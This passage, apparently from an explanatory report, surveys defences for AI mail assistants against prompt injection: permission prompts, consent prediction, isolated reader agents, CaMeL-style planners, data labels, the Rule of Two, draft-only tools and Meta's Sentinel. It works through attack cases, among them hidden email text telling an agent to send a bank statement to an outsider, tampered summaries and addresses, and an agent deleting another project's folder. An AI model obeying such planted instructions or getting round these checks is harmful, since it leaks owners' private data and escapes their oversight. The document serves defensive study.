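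The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six software developers. Of the 1,435 calls, 291 crossed a boundary that the user's earlier choices had set. Conleash caught 278 of them, and a blanket "Always Allow" caught none. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges whether an action is safe, caught 6. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. Auto mode let this through as an ordinary file operation. The comparison favours Conleash, since the researchers counted the kind of crossing it was designed to detect, while Auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. But it shows that a model judging safety can miss actions the user never agreed to.

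In the user study, the 16 participants chose "Always Allow" for 46.3% of decisions with Conleash, about 3.5 times as often as with the standard prompt. Each of those grants applied only within a boundary. Conleash approved 41.9% of calls without a prompt because they fell within an earlier grant. Fifteen participants preferred Conleash, and the other had no preference. Conleash enforced 45 of the 48 rules participants wrote, and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

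This is a direct test of whether fewer, better-bounded questions help, and the results are encouraging, since participants saw fewer prompts and gave narrower permissions. But fatigue builds up over weeks, and nine short tasks can't show whether people would still read the options after the two-hundredth prompt. A user in a hurry could pick the widest folder every time.

Many small, clearly limited approvals can also add up to a large one. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this accumulation among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. An owner who approves supplier folders one by one, as with files picked in Google Drive, could end up sharing the company's whole purchasing history without ever agreeing to do so.

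### Predicting what the user would allow

An assistant could ask even less often if it learned to predict the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers from 203 people in the United States. Each participant helped train an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data in situations such as booking travel or preparing taxes. They could say yes or no, either permanently or once. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

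The answers varied widely with the service and the purpose.

| Purpose and service | Always share | Share this time | Not this time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, Apple Music | 68.3% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Work, calendar | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Work, email | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Finance, banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| Travel, cloud drive | 17.8% | 56.3% | 9.6% | 16.4% |

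For work email, more than half of the answers were "yes, but ask me next time". A standing mail token can't limit access in this way, but forwarding a message does so automatically.

Almost everyone agreed about sharing their music history, but people split nearly evenly on account credentials and employment details. Individuals were more consistent, and for 46.3% of participants the share of requests they allowed hardly changed from one area of life to another.

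Participants weren't very good at spotting unnecessary requests. They shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they believed the items were needed, and about 38% of the time even when they recognised that they weren't. The ask-and-hand-over loop may therefore expose more data than necessary, because it depends on the owner refusing what the task doesn't require.

The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's answers from their earlier decisions, their background and the choices of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. The test used only the "always" and "never" answers, and 5,244 of those 7,563 were "always", so a program that shared everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. With no earlier decisions to learn from, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than that program. With answers to one to four scenarios, its accuracy rose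 to 77.7%. Its accuracy was highest, at 94.4%, when it decided only the cases where its confidence was greatest, but those were about a quarter of the total.

The model shared data against the person's wishes in 15.2% of the cases where they would have refused, and withheld it in 14.8% of the cases where they would have agreed. For 1,000 requests with the same mix of answers, that means

- 307 × 0.152 ≈ 47 items shared against the person's wishes,
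- 693 × 0.148 ≈ 103 items wrongly withheld.

Wrongly withholding an item usually leads to a question or a delay, though a delay could matter if a contract is about to renew. An item wrongly shared may be impossible to take back. The errors also varied by situation. The model refused 87.5% of requests for payment details that people would have allowed, so someone using it to shop would still have to step in often. In social situations, it wrongly shared 23.3% of what people wanted to keep private.

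Whether to rely on such a model depends on how much worse one error is than the other. People wanted to share 92.8% of the items that the model chose to share. If a wrongful disclosure is c times as bad as a wrongful refusal, sharing those items is better on average than withholding them when

0.072 × c < 0.928, or c < 13

Sending a film preference to the wrong service easily meets that condition, but sending a passport scan doesn't, so the assistant should ask before sending the scan even when the model predicts that the user would say yes.

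Predicting a new user's choices is harder still. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested nine recent models on the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including Wu and colleagues'. The models were given people's backgrounds, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy, but none of their earlier decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of the answers. This score isn't comparable with 85.1%, because most questions had four or five possible answers instead of two. Stated attitudes often didn't match what people did, so an assistant that asks new users how much they care about privacy won't learn much about which emails it may read. The models had the most difficulty predicting the answers of people with the most experience of AI and chatbots.

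## Letting the assistant read widely but not act on what it reads

Narrow access can keep out useful messages, such as the delivery company's note in the invoice dispute, along with hostile ones. The main argument for standing access is that it avoids this loss. A hostile message does damage when it changes what the assistant does or when private data leaves afterwards, not merely when the assistant reads it. If something reliably prevented both, the assistant could safely read all 40,000 messages.

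A language model is a poor choice for that job. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%, and that nobody can prove the model will always enforce a rule. The designs below therefore rely mostly on ordinary software and on withholding tools from the model.

### A separate reader for each message

OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers*, a setup guide for the open-source agent, recommends giving incoming mail to a separate reader agent. Each new message starts a fresh run in its own sandbox. The reader agent can't open the main agent's files, browse the web, run programs or schedule tasks. Its only tool reports the status of its session. It is prompted to summarise the email as untrusted data and to ignore any links or instructions in it. OpenClaw keeps the output in the run's transcript and doesn't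 deliver it anywhere automatically.

Suppose a stranger emails the owner an ordinary-looking question about an order. The email also contains hidden instructions for the assistant to find the latest bank statement and send it to an outside address.

1. OpenClaw passes the message to the reader. The main agent, which has the owner's files and accounts, doesn't receive it.
2. The reader's model processes the hidden text along with the rest. Assume the worst, that the model obeys.
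3. The model can't find a bank statement, because it has no tool for searching the mailbox. It also can't send mail or open a web address.
4. The model writes a summary, which stays in the transcript.
5. The next message gets a new run and a new sandbox, so the hidden text can't affect how the reader handles it.

The theft fails even though the model followed the attacker's instructions. The only email within its reach was the one the attacker wrote.

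However, the attacker can still control the summary. It might include a false claim that the supplier has changed its bank details, and an owner who reads only the summary won't notice the strange sender or awkward wording of the original. The summary could also contain instructions, and if the main agent reads them, it has the permissions to carry them out. OpenClaw lets agents communicate with each other by default, but the guide explains how to switch this off or limit it to particular pairs.

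The guide suggests testing the reader with an email that contains a harmless instruction, and counting it as a failure if the reader tries to follow a link or run a command. This test would reveal a badly configured reader, but it would show little about how easily a skilled attacker could manipulate the summaries.

Isolation also limits how much the reader can help. A reader that sees only the invoice can't compare it with the order. In the dispute, six readers would write six summaries, and the owner or another agent would have to combine them. If an agent did, it would be reading summaries that hostile mail may have influenced.

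### Planning without reading the mail

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes Willison's dual LLM pattern, in which one model directs the work without reading what strangers write. This privileged model takes the owner's request and decides which tools to use. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software stores that content in named variables, which the privileged model can refer to but not open.

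If the owner asks for a summary of the supplier's latest email, the privileged model instructs the software to fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarise it, and show the owner the result. The privileged model's input indicates that a summary exists but never includes the summary's text.

In the original version of the pattern, the quarantined model can also give the planner an answer from a fixed list, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. If the choices are invoice, order, complaint and other, a hostile email can cause the model to pick the wrong one, but the email's text can't reach the planner through the answer, which carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

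This protects the choice of actions, but an attacker can still tamper with their details. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send a signed order to the address in the supplier's email. Hidden text could make the quarantined model pick out the attacker's address instead. The software would then carry out the plan as written and send the order to the attacker.

Such an attack may not need hidden instructions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and stores its details, including an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The agent follows the user's request but uses the attacker's account number.

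### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control deals with this by attaching a label to every value. Anything derived from a value inherits its label. Software checks the labels against a fixed rule before each action. Kolluri and colleagues use two kinds of label.

An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If any input is untrusted, so is the result:

T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. Only someone who may read every source may read what the assistant derives from them. If the owner and the supplier may read the invoice, and the owner and the delivery company may read the note about missing boxes, then a text based on both has this list of readers:

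{owner, supplier} ∩ {owner, delivery company} = {owner}

One rule permits a consequential action only if the assistant decided on it using trusted information. Another permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if either condition is met.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines labels with the two-model pattern. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model writes the plan as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks those records and allows or denies the call. In the signed-order example, the record would show that the address came from an email, so a policy could refuse to send the order there.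 On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Microsoft has built a similar system, FIDES, into its toolkit for developers as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an assistant that sorts public bug reports. A malicious report gets the model to open a file of secrets. FIDES allows this but marks the session as containing private data. When the model tries to post the secrets in a public comment, FIDES blocks the call because the commenting tool accepts only public data, so the theft fails even though the model didn't detect the attack. The same kind of rule for mail would let an assistant search everything but stop a hijacked one from posting the results.

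The protection depends on developers labelling their data correctly. FIDES treats anything from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgot to label a mail connector would leave it unprotected. Once the model has read one untrusted item, such as a mail assistant's first email, FIDES treats the rest of the session as untrusted unless the developer removes that item.

CaMeL and FIDES would handle the search for the delivery company's note differently, because a name in one of the supplier's messages prompted it. CaMeL's planner can't see the messages, so it would miss the note unless its original program included a step for following up such names. The FIDES planner can choose to read the text, but doing so marks its context as untrusted. It could still run the second search, which changes nothing outside the system, but it would need the owner's approval to send the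 reply, a small burden when one approval covers the whole dispute.

### What the labels cost in completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues report that defences like CaMeL and FIDES have cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Later results range from large losses to gains. The table compares SPA with and without its label checks. It also compares an ordinary agent with Prudentia, a system that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES.

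| System and test | Completed without | Completed with | Attack success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| SPA, AgentDojo tasks spread over several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Prudentia with o4-mini, simulated GitLab | 64.6% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Prudentia with o4-mini, simulated Reddit | 36.1% | 63.9% | 0% |

The results differ mainly because some tasks depend more on outside text than others. In the GitLab and Reddit tests, the user asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent could decide what to do without reading anything a stranger had written. Prudentia completed more of these tasks because the ordinary agent read the hostile text and often got confused. Many AgentDojo tasks require the agent to take information from an email or web page and use it in an action, and SPA's checks rejected many plans for these tasks even when there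 was no attack.

Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual way of measuring how much a defense reduces an agent's usefulness. Studies compare a defended agent that may not ask for help with an undefended one that can do anything without approval, but real products often ask before consequential actions. If an undefended agent using o3-mini had to ask before every such action, it could finish only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without an approval. FIDES finished 50.1% without one, and Prudentia 59.1%.

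Part of Prudentia's gain comes from telling the planner which rules apply, so it can avoid breaking them. It can also ask the user to vouch for an entire item. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once rather than each job. But if the email contains hidden text from an attacker, approving it would make that text trusted data. In their AgentDojo evaluation, Kolluri and colleagues assume that users reject harmful requests, but a tired user might not.

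Papers on other systems from 2026 report smaller losses of usefulness. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) present SEAgent in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. It had an attack success rate of 0% and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, though they measured protection and usefulness on separate benchmarks. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) blocked every AgentDojo injection but one, with usefulness comparable to CaMeL's. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another. The benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack, which seems harsh, but as with the false summary, the attacker's words still reached the user.

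*Environment Steering* (2026) tested rules on data flow with five models. On AgentDojo, average task success rose by 12.7% and attack success fell by 23.7%. On AgentDyn, where the attack and the information needed for the task are in the same document, task success rose by 6.5% and attack success fell by 40.9%. In a test on OpenClaw, the system improved both measures for most of the models. Some of its checks use a language model to judge content, so they can't offer the guarantee that a fixed rule does.

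Filters that try to recognise hostile text can interfere more with ordinary tasks and protect less. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut DeepSeek-v4-Pro's completion rate on harmless tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. It stopped every attack in a standard set, but attacks adapted to it succeeded 8.2% of the time.

### The Rule of Two

Label systems require changes to the assistant's software, which an owner usually can't make. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, aimed at developers, that needs only a list of what an assistant can do. It asks whether, in a single session, the assistant can:

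- (A) process untrustworthy inputs,
- (B) access sensitive systems or private data,
- (C) change something or communicate externally.

An assistant may work by itself with any two of these. If it needs all three, it also needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule is based partly on the lethal trifecta, but C also covers actions that send no data out, such as deleting a file.

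Applied to the owner's mail assistant, the rule gives these results:

| Arrangement | A | B | C | May work unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull, free to send mail | Yes | 40,000 messages | Yes | No |
| Pull, drafts for the owner to send, no web access | Yes | 40,000 messages | No | Yes |
| Pull, reads only trusted senders' mail | No | Those senders' mail | Yes | Yes |
| Push, answers only in the chat | Yes | Six messages | No | Yes |
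| Push, with web access | Yes | Six messages | Yes | No |

The rule allows an assistant with standing access to 40,000 messages if it can't send data out, but rejects one that has a web browser, even if it has been forwarded only six messages. This makes sense if the first assistant really has no way to send data out. But the rule considers only whether an assistant has private data, not how much or how sensitive it is, and an owner might reasonably accept the risk of six messages about an invoice leaking. The third row, which relies on trusted senders, is also weaker than it looks, because an attacker can take over a trusted sender's account.

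Meta allows an assistant to switch pairs during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private data. Starting a new session also resets the count, but saved memory can carry hostile text into the new session.

Meta conceded that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Less than a year later, it launched Muse, which works in the background, reads mail from strangers and can send replies.

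### Drafts and recipient rules

The simplest limit on a mail assistant is to let it write mail but not send it. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes how the company built this limit into its connector for Proton Mail. In one mode, the assistant can file, label and draft mail but doesn't have the five tools that send it. Considus prefers removing a tool to having the model refuse to use it, because hostile text might persuade the model to use it anyway.

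Draft-only access prevents theft by email, but not through a web browser if the assistant has one. The owner also has to read and send each draft. At 20 seconds each, five drafts a day take about 10 hours a year, the same as forwarding five messages a day. Nothing goes out while the owner is asleep. A draft with the wrong bank details can still do harm if the owner sends it without checking.

When sending is on, Considus limits who can receive mail. The connector records where it found each address. It allows addresses that appeared in a message's headers, such as the sender's, but refuses those that appeared only in the body or an attachment. The model can't override this, although the owner can add exceptions in a settings file. The rule stops an email from directing stolen data to a new recipient named in its text. It also blocks reasonable requests, such as a supplier asking for a copy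 to be sent to its accountant.

The rule seems to leave a gap for an attacker who uses their own address. Anyone who writes to the owner appears in a From header, so the connector would count them as a correspondent and allow a reply. Considus also requires the assistant to confirm that the user has approved each message, but admits that a misled assistant could supply the confirmation itself. This account comes from the product's maker and includes no attack success rates.

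### Link checks and Lockdown Mode

Web addresses need a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that OpenAI checks the exact address rather than relying on a list of approved sites, because reputable sites can redirect visitors elsewhere and strict lists produce too many warnings. OpenAI keeps an index of public pages, built without access to anyone's conversations. If an address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's private data. Otherwise, the model has to try another site or the user has to approve the link.

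This blocks the method ShadowLeak used. It doesn't make the page itself trustworthy, as OpenAI acknowledges, and it may not stop Babo's trick of spelling out data through the choice of public addresses.

The check is least convenient for the links people get in personal mail. A parcel-tracking page, a shared document or a payment page for one invoice often has an address that nobody else has seen, so the owner would have to approve it.

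Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026, is stricter. OpenAI said then that the mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. It also switches off some features where OpenAI can't guarantee that data will stay private. In June, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* that the company was rolling the mode out but didn't think most users needed it.

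Stored pages are good enough for looking up how a refund works, but their prices and stock information may be out of date. An assistant limited to them could miss price drops, such as the one on a television that a dot noticed.

### Muse's Sentinel

According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta designed Muse on the assumption that an attacker may already have misled the agent. The agent runs in an isolated part of its virtual machine and doesn't see the user's real credentials. Everything it sends to the outside world has to pass through Sentinel, which it can't override. Sentinel either finds an existing permission that covers the action or asks the user. The question reaches the user without passing through the model, so a hijacked model can't reword it.

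OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't show which actions someone has authorised. Sentinel also checks whether an action was authorised, so it can stop a message that a mail token alone would allow.

The drawback is that some work has to wait for the user. A user can avoid the wait by granting broader permissions, but Sentinel then allows more actions, including any an attacker wants that fall within those permissions.

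Sentinel hasn't made Muse immune to attack. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that prompt injection occasionally got past the guardrails in tests before launch. Meta offers up to $130,000 for an injection that affects a single user. An attacker may also bypass the check. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malware already on the computer capture the token used to control the agent. Meta fixed it within a day. Sentinel limits what a misled agent can do, but it probably gives less protection against an attacker who can give orders as the user.

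### Tasks that depend on what a stranger wrote

Some tasks depend on instructions in outside text, such as when an owner asks the assistant to do whatever the accountant's latest email asks for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies these as tasks the two-model pattern can't solve, because the planner would have to read the untrusted text to know what to do.

Following outside instructions is often useful, as when an assistant learns to use a new tool by reading its documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web page that loads code from other sites. Browsers can run such code fairly safely because they track which address each script came from and can restrict what it does. Assistants rarely have an equally reliable record of where an instruction came from. Labels are meant to provide one, but they don't show whether the accountant's request is sensible.

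An operator can reduce the risk by giving specific instructions. *AutoDojo* compared banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. Without a defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the task, and 66.7% when the user left the action open. Asking the assistant to pay the supplier $300 is therefore safer than asking it to deal with the supplier's email.

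An always-on assistant often has no specific request to work from. Under a strict label rule, it could read a new message and notify the owner but would have to ask before doing anything consequential. That would still be enough for the contract that doubles in price on Friday, since the owner only needs a warning in time to cancel. It would also be enough for the way Siegler uses Muse and dots.

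### Disclosures and copies that remain

Labels can't reliably stop an assistant from disclosing something through misjudgement. Only the driver and the owner may read the driver's email about chemotherapy, so a strict rule would stop the assistant from mentioning the illness to a customer. But it would also stop the assistant from passing on a new delivery date, because the customer didn't receive the delivery company's email either. The looser rule, which accepts any message the owner asked for, could let both facts out. The labels show who received an email, which isn't enough to decide what the owner may tell someone else.

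Kolluri and colleagues let users vouch for untrusted data but decided against letting them lower a confidentiality label. Whether private information may go to someone depends on the situation, so they ask the user to approve each call instead. The user still has to read the message and notice the problem.

These defences also leave the provider with copies of the data. A quarantined reader has to process every message, so all 50 of the owner's daily emails go to whichever company runs the model. In OpenClaw's sample configuration, that company is OpenAI.

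Muse keeps each user's data on that user's own virtual machine, but Sheasha says it sends limited data elsewhere to run the model and collect technical information. SiliconANGLE, citing Wired's interview with Meta vice president David Singleton, reports that Meta technically could look inside these machines but its policies forbid it. Users have to trust Meta to follow those policies until it offers a planned "Confidential VM", which nobody else can open because users hold the keys.
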